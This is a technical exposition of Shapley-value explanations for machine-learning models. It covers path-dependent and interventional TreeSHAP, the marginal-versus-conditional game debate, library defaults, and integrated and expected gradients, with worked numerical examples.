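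Path-dependent TreeSHAP is also much faster than the alternatives available when it appeared. One data set in the 2019 paper covers 10,745 visits by patients with chronic kidney disease and has 333 features. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that explaining it with sampling methods would have taken almost two days of processor time. The later interventional version of TreeSHAP, which solves the marginal game, has to go through a background set for every prediction. In a timing test by Liu and colleagues with 8,000 inputs and an equally large background set, the interventional version took 295 seconds and the path-dependent version took 0.09 seconds.

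TreeSHAP also performed better than the Saabas method in tests. Lundberg and colleagues trained a model to score the sentiment of tweets about airlines. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they took the feature with the most negative attribution and replaced its value with the one from a random training tweet. The scores rose most when TreeSHAP had chosen the feature. This supports averaging over orderings, but it doesn't show that TreeSHAP estimates the conditional game well, because the replacement value didn't depend on the rest of the tweet.

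In 2026, Wettenstein and colleagues still called path-dependent SHAP the most widely used variant. They attributed this to its efficiency, but acknowledged that it can give equivalent trees different explanations. XGBoost also computes path-dependent SHAP when a user requests feature contributions.

If the marginal game is the target, the case for doing without a background set is weaker, because a small set is often enough. On the 96 data sets, the importance of a leading component changed by more than 30% in 18 cases with 50 background rows, in 9 with 100 rows, and in 33 with the tree walk.

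## The dispute over absent features and interventional TreeSHAP, 2019 to 2020

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different attributions to two trees that compute the same function. The marginal and conditional games avoid this problem because neither depends on how a tree arranges its splits. In 2019 and 2020, researchers argued over which of the two an explanation should use. During this period, Lundberg and his co-authors published a second tree algorithm, now called interventional TreeSHAP, which computes the Shapley values of the marginal game exactly.

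### The causal argument for the marginal game

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats attribution as a causal question, starting from the difference between observing a value and setting it. Suppose a common cause influences three features of a model. If we observe that feature 1 is high, we should also change our expectations about features 2 and 3, so the average output among such cases reflects all three features. If we instead set feature 1 to a high value, the other two keep their usual distribution, and any change in the average output is due to feature 1.

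Causal claims usually require assumptions about what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues avoid these by separating the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The only causal relation they need is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any model. If we fix the inputs in S at their explained values and let the others follow their usual joint distribution, the expected output is v(S) in the marginal game.

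Their example is the model f = x₁ with two binary features that always have the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At the input (1,1), the marginal game gives the features Shapley values of 0.5 and 0. The conditional game gives each feature 0.25, even though changing the second input never changes the output.

Lundberg and Lee had presented the marginal game as a convenient approximation to the conditional game. Janzing and colleagues consider the marginal game correct and the original conditional definition a mistake. In their view, Kernel SHAP therefore needs no repair, and attempts to bring it closer to the conditional game, such as the one by Aas and colleagues, make it worse.

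The argument's weakness is that it covers only the model's inputs. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) contrasts it with causal Shapley values, which do not separate real features from model inputs and require a causal graph of the features. Suppose a health model uses exercise and weight. The marginal game changes the exercise input without adjusting weight, but a person who took up exercise might also lose weight. "Interventional" attributions therefore describe the effect of editing the model's inputs, which can differ from the effect of changing the feature in real life.

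Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, using simulated Gaussian data and smartphone sensor data. Marginal attributions came closer than conditional ones to βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which they defined as the correct answer. Because this formula is the closed form for the marginal game, the conditional attributions were bound to look worse wherever features were correlated. The experiments therefore cannot show which game is preferable.

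### Axioms for the model

Sundararajan and Najmi also favor games that set inputs directly, but they argue from axioms. They restate the standard axioms, which concern the set function v, in terms of the model f. A feature is then a dummy if changing it never changes f, whatever values the other features have. The conditional game violates the dummy axiom whenever it gives such a feature a nonzero attribution. In a lasso they trained on data from 442 diabetes patients, seven of the ten features had a coefficient of zero, but the conditional game still gave those seven nonzero attributions.

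Another of their axioms is demand monotonicity. If f never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature in the explained input, with the others unchanged, must not lower its attribution. Their counterexample for the conditional game is f = 100x₁ + x₂, where the inputs (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) are equally common. Working through it gives these attributions for x₂:

| Explained input | Prediction | Marginal φ₂ | Conditional φ₂ |
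|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 100 | −0.67 | 16.1 |
| (1,1) | 101 | 0.33 | −7.9 |

Raising x₂ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction but lowers x₂'s conditional attribution by 24. In these data, x₂ = 0 occurs only when x₁ = 1, so a low x₂ indicates a high output.

Sundararajan and Najmi then prove that, under some technical conditions, the baseline game's Shapley values are the only attributions for f that satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units or zero point, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its attribution. The proof turns each attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems and applies a theorem from economics. Averaging over baselines preserves dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity, so the marginal game's Shapley values satisfy them too.

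The averaging can break symmetry. Suppose f = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If x₁ is 2 with probability p and x₂ is 2 with probability q, the attributions at (2,2) are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi count the difference as a violation of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues answer that a value farther from its mean contributes more to the prediction's deviation from the mean. Their answer is convincing, because if x₁ were always 2, it could not explain why this prediction is higher than others.

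The claim that the conditional game violates linearity is weaker. Sundararajan and Najmi use a data set in which the input (5,5) is very rare and (1,1) and (1,2) are equally common. They explain x₂² and x₁ at (5,5), each with its own feature as the only player, and then explain the sum with both features as players. Feature 2 gets 22.5 and 0 in the separate explanations but 13.25 in the joint one. If both features are players throughout, feature 2 gets 11.25 and 2, which add up to 13.25. The conditional v(S) is an average of the model's outputs, so it is always linear in f for a fixed set of players. The example shows that conditional attributions depend on which features the analyst includes, as the experiment with body mass index did.

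Defenders of the conditional game can also reject the new dummy axiom. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by Frye, Feige and Rowat, interprets symmetry as equal credit for features that are equally informative about the model's prediction, so an unused feature can earn credit for the information it carries. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) restates the axioms for the model and the data density together. A feature must then receive zero credit only if neither the model nor the density depends on it, so an unused feature correlated with a used one can receive credit. The axioms can therefore support either game, depending on whether one applies them to the model alone or to the model and its data.

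### Inputs that cannot occur

The main objection to the marginal game is that it runs the model on combinations of values that do not exist. According to Chen and colleagues' 2020 paper on linear models, *Asymmetric Shapley values* objects that the game evaluates the model on "impossible data points". Frye returned to the subject with other co-authors in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020). Lundberg and colleagues give as examples pregnant men and patients with anemia but a normal hematocrit (the share of red cells in the blood).

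The effect can be large. Suppose two features are always equal and are 1 half the time, and a model returns 1 at (1,1), 0 at (0,0), 0 at (0,1) and 1,001 at (1,0). Its predictions are sensible for every input that can occur, so no test on real data would reveal the odd value at (1,0). But at (1,1), v({1}) in the marginal game is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1,001 = 501, and the attributions are (250.5, −250). These add up to the correct total of 0.5, but they come almost entirely from an output the model never produces in use. The conditional attributions are (0.25, 0.25).

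A supporter of the marginal game can reply that the model would return 1,001 if someone made a typing error or the population changed, and that the conditional attributions don't reflect this. The conditional game also gives (0.25, 0.25) for f = x₁, for f = x₂ and for every other model that makes the same predictions on possible inputs, so it can't show which feature the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi acknowledge a problem with the baseline game, which they favor. With images, it evaluates the model on pictures that mix black pixels with pixels from the original.

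Aas and colleagues warn more broadly that assuming independence "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model. For linear models, this is true only if the conditional game is the target. A change in one feature has the same effect on a linear model's output everywhere, so evaluating the model on impossible inputs cannot produce unexpected outputs like the 1,001. Trees are more prone to this problem because an impossible input still ends up in some leaf, and training set that leaf's output to fit other data.

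### Choosing by purpose

Some critics considered the existence of two rival games fatal to Shapley explanations. Chen and colleagues argued instead that the choice of game depends on what the explanation is for. They called marginal attributions "true to the model" and conditional ones "true to the data".

A rejected loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model reached its decision. Crediting a feature that the model ignores would mislead the applicant, so the dummy axiom for the model is desirable and the marginal game is the better choice. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response has little interest in any one model, since many others might fit the data equally well. If a group of correlated genes is informative, the biologist wants to see all of them, including those the model dropped. The dummy axiom is undesirable in this case because it gives the dropped genes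 no credit. Chen and colleagues think that most applications of explainable AI resemble the loan case.

This advice is sensible, but the two slogans are too strong. Conditional attributions still explain the model's output, so they cannot reveal a relationship in the data that the model has missed completely. They also give credit to genes that are only correlated with the cause. The elastic net experiment showed that a biologist can get much of the benefit by changing the model and keeping the marginal game. Chen and colleagues suggest that future work could rewrite the features as independent factors, which would make the two games give the same attributions.

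Benchmarks can't easily settle the dispute, because a test that hides features has to replace their values with others. In their 2019 benchmark, Lundberg and colleagues replaced hidden features with their means, with values from random training rows, or with values predicted from the correlations in the data. These correspond to a mean baseline, the marginal game and a Gaussian version of the conditional game. They note that the correlation-based tests avoid unrealistic inputs but favor methods that credit correlated features.

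*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the interventional and observational approaches a source of controversy. The terms are confusing enough that it cites Aas and Frye for the interventional approach and Sundararajan and Najmi for the observational one, the opposite of what they argued.

### One baseline and one leaf

The marginal game has a practical advantage for tree models, because an algorithm can compute its Shapley values exactly without estimating any conditional distribution. Lundberg and colleagues introduced this algorithm as Independent Tree SHAP in their 2019 preprint, mainly to explain transformed outputs such as a model's loss, which require a separate calculation for each baseline. Laberge and Pequignot gave the first detailed proof that the algorithm is correct in *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022),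 and the derivation here follows theirs.

With one tree, one explained input x and one baseline, each set S gives a hybrid of x and the baseline that ends in exactly one leaf. So v(S) is a sum over the leaves, where each leaf contributes its output if the hybrid reaches it and 0 otherwise. As in path-dependent TreeSHAP, we can solve a separate game for each leaf and add the results.

Each split on the way to a leaf sends x and the baseline either towards the leaf or away from it. There are four possibilities:

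- Both go towards the leaf. The split then imposes no condition.
- Only x goes towards the leaf. The feature must be present.
- Only the baseline goes towards the leaf. The feature must be absent.
- Neither goes towards the leaf. No hybrid can reach it.

A path may split on the same feature more than once. If one split requires the feature to be present and another requires it to be absent, no hybrid can reach the leaf.

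For a leaf that some hybrid can reach, let A be the set of features that must be present and B the set that must be absent, with sizes a and b. The other features are dummies in this leaf's game, so we can ignore them. Among subsets of the remaining a + b features, only A leads to the leaf, so the game's value is c, the leaf's output, for A and 0 for every other subset.

A feature in A changes the value of this game only if it joins when the other a − 1 members of A are present and every member of B is absent. It then raises the value from 0 to c. The Shapley weight of that one set gives its attribution:

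φᵢ = c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each feature in A.

A feature in B changes the value only if it joins when exactly the features in A are present. It then lowers the value from c to 0, so

φⱼ = −c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each feature in B.

In an ordering of the features, a feature in A gets credit when the rest of A comes before it and all of B comes after it. Owen's formula gives the same result. The leaf's multilinear extension on the diagonal is c qᵃ(1 − q)ᵇ, and the derivative with respect to a feature in A integrates to the fraction above.

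As a check, suppose we explain (1,0) with the baseline (0,1) in the AND model. Both predictions are 0. The leaf with output 1 requires feature 1 to come from x and feature 2 to come from the baseline, so a = b = 1. Feature 1 gets ½ and feature 2 gets −½. Enumerating all four sets gives the same result, because v is 1 for {1} and 0 for the other three.

Efficiency also follows from the formula. If a and b are both positive, the positive shares of the a features cancel the negative shares of the b features. If b = 0 and a is positive, only x reaches the leaf, and the a features get c/a each, which add up to f(x). If a = 0 and b is positive, only the baseline reaches the leaf, and the b features get −c/b each. If both are 0, x and the baseline reach the same leaf, so their predictions are equal and every attribution is zero.

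### Collecting the sums in one traversal

The algorithm walks down the tree from the root and keeps track of A and B. At each split, it does one of three things:

1. If x and the baseline take the same branch, it follows that branch and leaves A and B unchanged.
2. If they take different branches and the feature is already in A or B, it follows x's branch for a feature in A and the baseline's branch for a feature in B.
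3. If they take different branches and the feature is new, it follows both. It adds the feature to A on x's side and to B on the baseline's side.

These rules skip every leaf that no hybrid can reach. When the walk arrives at a leaf, the simplest method is to add the leaf's contribution to each feature in A and B. That takes O(LD) time for a tree with L leaves and depth D.

Lundberg and colleagues avoid the loop. Each leaf gives every feature in A the same positive share and every feature in B the same negative share, so it only has to return those two numbers. Each split adds up the positive and negative shares from below separately and passes both totals upwards. Where the walk followed both branches, the split's feature gets the positive total from x's side and the negative total from the baseline's side. This is correct because the feature is in A for every leaf the walk visits on x's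 side and in B for every leaf it visits on the baseline's side.

If the factorial weights are stored in a lookup table, each node requires a fixed amount of work. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits, so one tree and one baseline take O(L) time. T trees and R baselines take O(TRL). Dividing the summed attributions by R gives the average over the background set.

(Two lines of the pseudocode in the 2019 preprint appear to be misprints. It stops at any leaf with a = 0, although such a leaf should give negative shares to the features in B, and it passes the arguments of the weight function in the wrong order. If a tree has a single split and returns 0 for x and 5 for the baseline, the early stop gives an attribution of 0 when the right answer is −5.)

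Laberge and Pequignot adapt the proof to interactions between pairs of features and to categorical features encoded as several 0/1 columns. The adapted algorithm can give each categorical feature a single attribution, which prevents credit from moving between its columns when the analyst changes the reference level.

### The AND tree again

Path-dependent TreeSHAP gave (0.45, 0.15) or (0.15, 0.45) for the AND model at (1,1), depending on which feature is at the root. In the interventional version, only the leaf with output 1 contributes, because the others have c = 0. The explained input goes towards that leaf at both splits, so B is always empty, and A contains the features that are 0 in the baseline.

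| Baseline | Weight | A | a | Attributions (φ₁, φ₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.4 | {1, 2} | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (1,1) | 0.4 | empty | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (1,0) | 0.1 | {2} | 1 | (0, 1) |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | {1} | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Weighted average | | | | (0.3, 0.3) |

This calculation does not use the order of the two splits, so the result is (0.3, 0.3) whichever feature is at the root.

In the tree with x₁ at the root, x and the baseline (0,0) separate at the root, so the traversal follows both branches. The baseline's branch is a leaf with output 0 and contributes nothing. On x's branch, they separate again at the split on x₂. The leaf with output 1 has a = 2 and b = 0, so its positive share is 1! × 0!/2! = ½. The traversal adds this ½ to feature 2 at the split on x₂, then passes it up and adds the same ½ to feature 1 at the root.

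### Exact for the background set, estimated for the population

Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for the marginal game defined by the chosen background set. If that set is a random sample, these values only estimate the Shapley values of the population's marginal game.

The AND example shows how large the error can be. The attribution of feature 1 is 0.5, 0, 0 or 1 depending on the baseline, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.33. With 100 random baselines, the standard error is 0.033, and a 95% interval is about 0.3 ± 0.065. With 1,000 baselines, the standard error falls to 0.010. Drawing a new background set reveals this error, but repeating the calculation with the same set does not, because the attributions are identical each time.

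Interventional TreeSHAP also slows as the number of baselines, R, grows. By the worst-case formulas, it takes roughly R/D² times as long as path-dependent TreeSHAP, which runs in O(TLD²) time. Lundberg and colleagues used 200 baselines in their experiments, and their chronic kidney disease model had 2,300 trees of depth 5. By this estimate, the interventional version takes about eight times as long for that model. It visits at most about 15 million leaves for one prediction.

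### How slow the sampling methods were

The 2019 preprint compares the tree algorithms with the sampling methods Kernel SHAP and IME. One test used simulated data sets of increasing size and XGBoost models with 1,000 trees. Lundberg and colleagues ran each method ten times and measured how much the attributions varied. The tree algorithm's results did not vary, while the sampling methods needed model evaluations in proportion to the number of features to keep their variation constant.

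Another test used the kidney data, with the mean of the data as the only baseline. It measured how far the sampling methods' estimates were from the exact values computed by interventional TreeSHAP. Lundberg and colleagues then worked out how long the sampling methods would take to produce reliable estimates for the whole data set, meaning estimates with a standard deviation below 1% of the tenth-largest attribution.

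| Quantity | Estimated processor time for the kidney data | Per visit, for 10,745 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions | 1.8 days | about 14 seconds |
| Interactions between pairs of features | 3.3 years | about 2.7 hours |

They regard these times as lower bounds, because the estimates leave out the sampling methods' own overhead and use only one baseline. They also say that sampling is often practical for explaining individual predictions. Fourteen seconds is tolerable for one patient, and the running time matters mostly when someone wants to explain a whole data set or compute interactions.

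The comparison is a fair test of speed because, for a single baseline, all the methods are meant to compute Shapley values for the same game. It doesn't help in deciding which game to use.

### What the software returns by default

At the time of the 2019 preprint, TreeExplainer, the tree module of the `shap` library, used the path-dependent game by default and offered the independent version as an option. According to a footnote in the paper by Janzing and colleagues, the developers had changed TreeExplainer in line with the causal argument by November 2019. Laberge and Pequignot reported in 2022 that the interventional version was the default whenever the user supplied a reference data set.

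If the user supplies no background set, `shap` uses the path-dependent version. Version 0.47, released in 2025, calls this rule "auto" and makes it the default. The built-in SHAP functions in XGBoost and LightGBM, another library for boosted trees, take no background set and use the training statistics stored in the trees.

| What the user runs | Game |
|---|---|
| TreeExplainer in `shap`, with a background set | Marginal |
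| TreeExplainer in `shap`, without a background set | Path-dependent |
| XGBoost's `pred_contribs` | Path-dependent |
| LightGBM's `pred_contrib` | Path-dependent |

The `shap` documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows. If the user passes an ordinary table with more than 100 rows, the library samples 100 of them by default. Someone who passes the full training set may believe that the attributions are exact for the training data when they are exact only for those 100 rows. To use more, the user must wrap the data in a masker, the library's object for replacing absent features, and raise its row limit.

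Two analysts can thus get different SHAP values for the same prediction of the same model because only one of them supplied a background set. A report of SHAP values for a tree model should name the variant and, if it is the interventional one, describe the background set.

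## Integrated gradients and expected gradients, 2017 to 2021

Interventional TreeSHAP is exact because each leaf of a tree defines a small game with a known solution. Neural networks have no leaves, but software can quickly compute their gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each feature. Integrated gradients and expected gradients use these gradients to compute attributions that add up to the change in output. Both methods compute the Aumann–Shapley value, which equals the Shapley value for some models but not all. Popular software nevertheless presents the results as approximate SHAP values.

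### Players who can be partly present

In an ordinary cooperative game, a player is either in a coalition or out of it. In 1974, Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley extended the theory to games with infinitely many players, each too small to matter alone. Applied to a model, this divides each feature into many tiny players, so a feature can be 30% present. If all the tiny players arrive in random order, almost exactly 30% of each feature's players are present when 30% of the total have arrived. All features therefore move together from absent to present, along a straight line from the baseline to the input being explained.

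The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley values differ for f = x₁²x₂ at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). In the usual Shapley game, each feature is one player and gets 1/2, because the output stays at 0 until both are present. If each feature is instead split into m equal players, each of which moves the feature 1/m of the way from the baseline to the input, feature 2's players together get 1/3 + 1/(6m) and feature 1's get the rest. With m = 2, feature 1's players get 7/12 and feature 2's get 5/12. As m grows, the attributions approach (2/3, 1/3), the Aumann–Shapley value.

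Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, describe this limit geometrically, showing that random walks on an ever finer grid concentrate around the diagonal. Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026), in *OperatorSHAP*, use the same limit for networks whose input is a physical quantity measured on a grid. A finer grid has more players, so its Shapley values are not comparable with those of a coarser one. In their experiment on a one-dimensional flow equation, Shapley values scaled by the number of players approached the Aumann–Shapley values as the grid grew from 32 to 128 points.

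### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, applied the Aumann–Shapley value to neural networks and called the method integrated gradients. With one baseline b, the attribution of feature i is

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

The integral averages the gradient along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from the baseline to the input. For x₁²x₂, both features equal α on the line, so the gradients are 2α² and α², which integrate to 2/3 and 1/3. Efficiency holds because the n integrands, each multiplied by its factor, add up to the rate at which the output changes along the line. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient over a finite number of points, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300.

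Integrated gradients was meant to avoid two faults of earlier methods. Plain gradients are zero where the output has flattened out, and DeepLIFT's attributions can depend on how a network is built. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gave different attributions for relu(relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + x₃ − 1) and relu(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), although the two are equal when every feature is between 0 and 1. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives each feature 1/3 in both networks, because it uses only the gradients of the whole function.

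(The formula that Sundararajan and colleagues print to explain DeepLIFT's fault doesn't show it. They claim that ratios of differences do not multiply along a chain of functions, but the terms in their formula cancel, so the two sides are equal whenever the denominators are nonzero. The fault appears only when several features or neurons feed into one.)

### When the two values agree

Owen's diagonal formula gives a short proof that the two values agree for multilinear functions such as x₁x₂x₃, which are linear in each variable separately. Let each feature j be present independently with probability qⱼ. Feature j has the value xⱼ when present and bⱼ when absent, so its expected value is bⱼ + qⱼ(xⱼ − bⱼ).

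1. Because f is linear in each variable and the features are independent, the expected output equals the output at the expected input. Owen's function is therefore F(q) = f(b + q(x − b)), with each feature using its own qⱼ.
2. Differentiating with respect to qᵢ gives (xᵢ − bᵢ) times ∂f/∂xᵢ at that point.
3. Setting every qⱼ to the same q and integrating from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value by Owen's formula. It is also the formula for integrated gradients, with q in place of α.

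The first step fails for x₁²x₂. A feature that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has expected value q, and its square also has expected value q, rather than q². So Owen's function is q₁q₂, while the model's value on the line is q₁²q₂.

Adding any functions of single features to f preserves the agreement, because both methods assign each such function's whole change to its own feature. Conversely, Sun and Sundararajan prove that if the two methods agree for every pair of baseline and input, f must be a multilinear function plus functions of single features. The methods can still agree on other models for a particular pair. For example, for x₁²x₂² at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), both methods give each feature 1/2 by symmetry.

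One of their examples is a firm whose spending is the product of an amount, a price and an exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Both the Shapley value and integrated gradients give about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

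*An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) compares the methods by the paths along which they add up gradients. The Shapley value averages over n! paths, each of which moves one feature at a time all the way from its baseline value to its explained value. The paper shows that if f is a sum of functions of single features, every path gives the same attributions. If f also includes products of two features, the path matters, but the average over the Shapley paths still equals the result for the straight line. The 2011 theorem is broader, since it allows products of any number of different features.

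With two features, the difference in attributions between two paths depends on the integral of the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂ over the area between the paths. The two Shapley paths run on opposite sides of the straight line and enclose equal areas with it. For x₁x₂ the mixed derivative is 1 everywhere, so the two paths' differences from the straight line cancel. For x₁²x₂ it is 2x₁, which is larger on the side where feature 1 moves first. Feature 2 gets 1 on that path, 0 on the other and 1/3 on the straight line. The differences are +2/3 and −1/3, and their average is the 1/6 gap between the Shapley value and integrated gradients.

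### The link to DeepLIFT's Rescale rule

For a single neuron, integrated gradients and Rescale are the same. Let f = g(h), where h = c + Σ wᵢxᵢ is a weighted sum and g is the activation function. The gradient with respect to feature i is wᵢ times the slope of g, and the average slope of g on the line is its total change divided by the change in h. So

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) × (g(h at x) − g(h at b)) / (h at x − h at b),

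which is Rescale. If h doesn't change, both methods use the derivative of g. Integrated gradients therefore makes the same error as Rescale on the neuron relu(2x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Both methods are linear in the network's output, so they also agree for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. With a second hidden layer they can differ, as in the example with three features.

### Expected gradients

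Integrated gradients requires a single baseline, which can be hard to choose. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, instead average integrated gradients over baselines from a background set and call the result expected gradients. Averaging the baseline game over the same set gives the marginal game, so wherever integrated gradients equals the baseline Shapley value for each baseline, expected gradients equals the marginal Shapley value.

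Averaging doesn't remove the gap for other models. If the background set for x₁²x₂ contains (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) once each, expected gradients gives (5/12, 1/3) at (1, 1), while the marginal Shapley values are 3/8 each. The gap is a quarter of its former size only because three of the four rows produce no gap.

The exact calculation would require an integral for every background row. Erion and colleagues avoid this by sampling both the row and the point on the line:

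1. Draw a baseline b from the background set and a number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at b + α(x − b), which gives the slope for every feature at once.
3. Multiply each slope by xᵢ − bᵢ.
4. Repeat and average.

The estimate is unbiased for expected gradients, and its standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. The random baseline and the random point both add variance. For the network relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which computes AND, and the correlated data from the first section, a single draw for feature 1 at (1, 1) is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Its mean is therefore 0.3, the same as the marginal Shapley value. Its standard deviation is 0.46, compared with 0.33 if we sampled only the baseline and computed the average over points exactly. With a fixed number of independently drawn points, it is best to draw a new baseline for each,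 because reusing baselines leaves more of their variance in the average.

For x₁²x₂ with the single baseline (0, 0), one draw of α attributes 2α² to feature 1 and α² to feature 2. These sum to 3α², which can be anywhere from 0 to 3, so efficiency holds only on average. After 10,000 draws, the estimate for feature 1 is close to 2/3, with a standard error of 0.006. The Shapley value is 1/2, about 28 standard errors away, and more draws would not close the gap because the estimate converges to 2/3.

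### Expected gradients as a training penalty

Erion and colleagues wanted to compute attributions quickly enough to use them during training. They added a penalty to the usual training loss for attributions with undesirable properties, such as large differences between the attributions of neighboring pixels. This is slow with integrated gradients, and they cite earlier work in which training took up to 30 times as long as usual. With expected gradients, they could use a single draw per training input, which requires one extra gradient call per step, and take the baselines from other inputs in the same batch.

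Erion and colleagues argue that one draw is enough because the noise averages out over many training steps. It does average out in the attributions, but not in a penalty that squares them. For feature 1 of x₁²x₂, the average square of a single draw is 0.8, while the square of the true attribution is about 0.44. A penalty based on single draws therefore also penalizes variation between draws. This may not make the penalty less useful, but it changes what training minimizes. They used one draw in the image experiments, 10 in the gene experiment and 100 in the survival experiment.

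The image penalty favored smooth attributions. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with it was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary model on very noisy images, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. When that drop was limited to at most 1%, the gain in robustness was modest.

The second experiment predicted how leukemia cells from 218 patients would respond to 145 drugs. The penalty used a published network of gene interactions to encourage related genes to have similar attributions. It improved predictions significantly across 10 retrainings. Neither randomly rewiring the network nor applying the penalty to plain gradients instead of expected gradients produced a significant improvement.

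In the third experiment, models predicted ten-year survival from health-survey data, with only 100 people for training and 100 for validation. Across 200 random samples, models trained with a penalty that concentrated attributions on a few features were more accurate and sparser than those trained with standard alternatives.

These experiments support the use of expected gradients in training, but they don't test how close it comes to the Shapley value. A separate comparison used 18 ablation scores on simulated data, and expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of them, usually by a small margin. The paper reports a p-value of 0.00007, which assumes the scores are independent. The scores come from the same benchmark and overlap heavily, so the p-value overstates the evidence.

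### Trees and discrete features

A decision tree's output is constant within each leaf's region and jumps at the boundaries, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Integrated gradients therefore gives every feature an attribution of zero, even when the output changes. Stiller and colleagues note that the same happens when a threshold turns a network's score into a yes-or-no prediction.

Ward and colleagues' Generalized Integrated Gradients handles the jumps separately. It follows the straight line through the tree and credits each jump to the feature whose split the line crosses. If the line crosses several features' splits at the same point, the method divides the jump among those features with the Shapley formula, using the outputs in the surrounding regions. Splits on k features create 2ᵏ regions around the point, so this can require sampling.

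Ward and colleagues claim that this method recovers the Shapley values when a tree models a game whose players are either in or out. Whether it does depends on where the splits are. Suppose a tree returns 1 if x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ > 0.5, and the features are binary. The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) crosses both splits at once, and each feature gets 1/2. If the second threshold is 0.6, the predictions for binary inputs stay the same, but the output jumps when the line crosses the split on x₂, and the attributions are (0, 1).

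Discrete features cause a similar problem in neural networks. Integrated gradients needs the model's output at values such as 0.37 for a feature that is always 0 or 1, which Ward and colleagues compare to adding half a player to a sports team. A network will return a number for such an input, but the data do not determine what that number should be. For example, x₁x₂ and x₁²x₂ make identical predictions on binary inputs and so have the same Shapley values, but integrated gradients gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first and (2/3, 1/3) for the second. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues represent words as numerical vectors and move in a straight line from a vector of zeros to the vectors for the actual words, but most points on that line do not correspond to any word.

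The line can also run along a kink, where the gradient doesn't exist. Both x₁ − relu(x₁ − x₂) and x₂ − relu(x₂ − x₁) compute the smaller of two features. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the input to the relu is always zero. Software usually treats the relu's slope at zero as zero, which gives attributions of (1, 0) for the first network and (0, 1) for the second. Softplus, a smooth version of the relu, has a slope of 1/2 at zero and gives (1/2, 1/2) for both. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) show that integrated gradients for networks with relus and maxima coincides with integrated gradients for their softplus approximations. Smoothing is therefore a natural way to settle such cases.

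### Axioms and the case for each value

For a single baseline, both values satisfy efficiency, linearity, dummy and symmetry, and neither depends on a feature's units or zero point. They differ on three other properties:

| Property | Shapley value (baseline game) | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| If f never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution | Yes | No |
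| Re-encoding a feature with any increasing function leaves attributions unchanged | Yes | No |
| Splitting a feature into parts that the model adds together leaves the total for the parts unchanged | No | Yes |

The function min(x₁, x₂) shows that integrated gradients lacks the first property. With a baseline of zeros and x₂ = 1, integrated gradients attributes 0.9 to feature 1 when x₁ = 0.9, because feature 1 is the smaller one along the whole path from the baseline. When x₁ rises to 1.1, feature 2 becomes the smaller one and feature 1's attribution falls to 0, while feature 1's Shapley value rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

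For the second property, suppose we replace the input x₁ with u = x₁². The function x₁²x₂ becomes ux₂, and integrated gradients changes from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2), although the model makes the same predictions. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each feature at one of its two values, so re-encoding a feature doesn't affect it.

The third property favors integrated gradients. Suppose a bonus depends on combined sales in two regions, relu(x₁ + x₂ − 2), and the regions sell 1 and 2 units. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives the regions 1/3 and 2/3, in proportion to sales, while the Shapley value gives each 1/2. If the company splits the second region into two that sell 1 unit each, all three regions get 1/3 under both methods. The first region's Shapley value falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although its sales and the bonus are unchanged. According to Sun and Sundararajan,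 economists characterized the Aumann–Shapley value partly by requiring this proportional division whenever a cost depends only on total demand.

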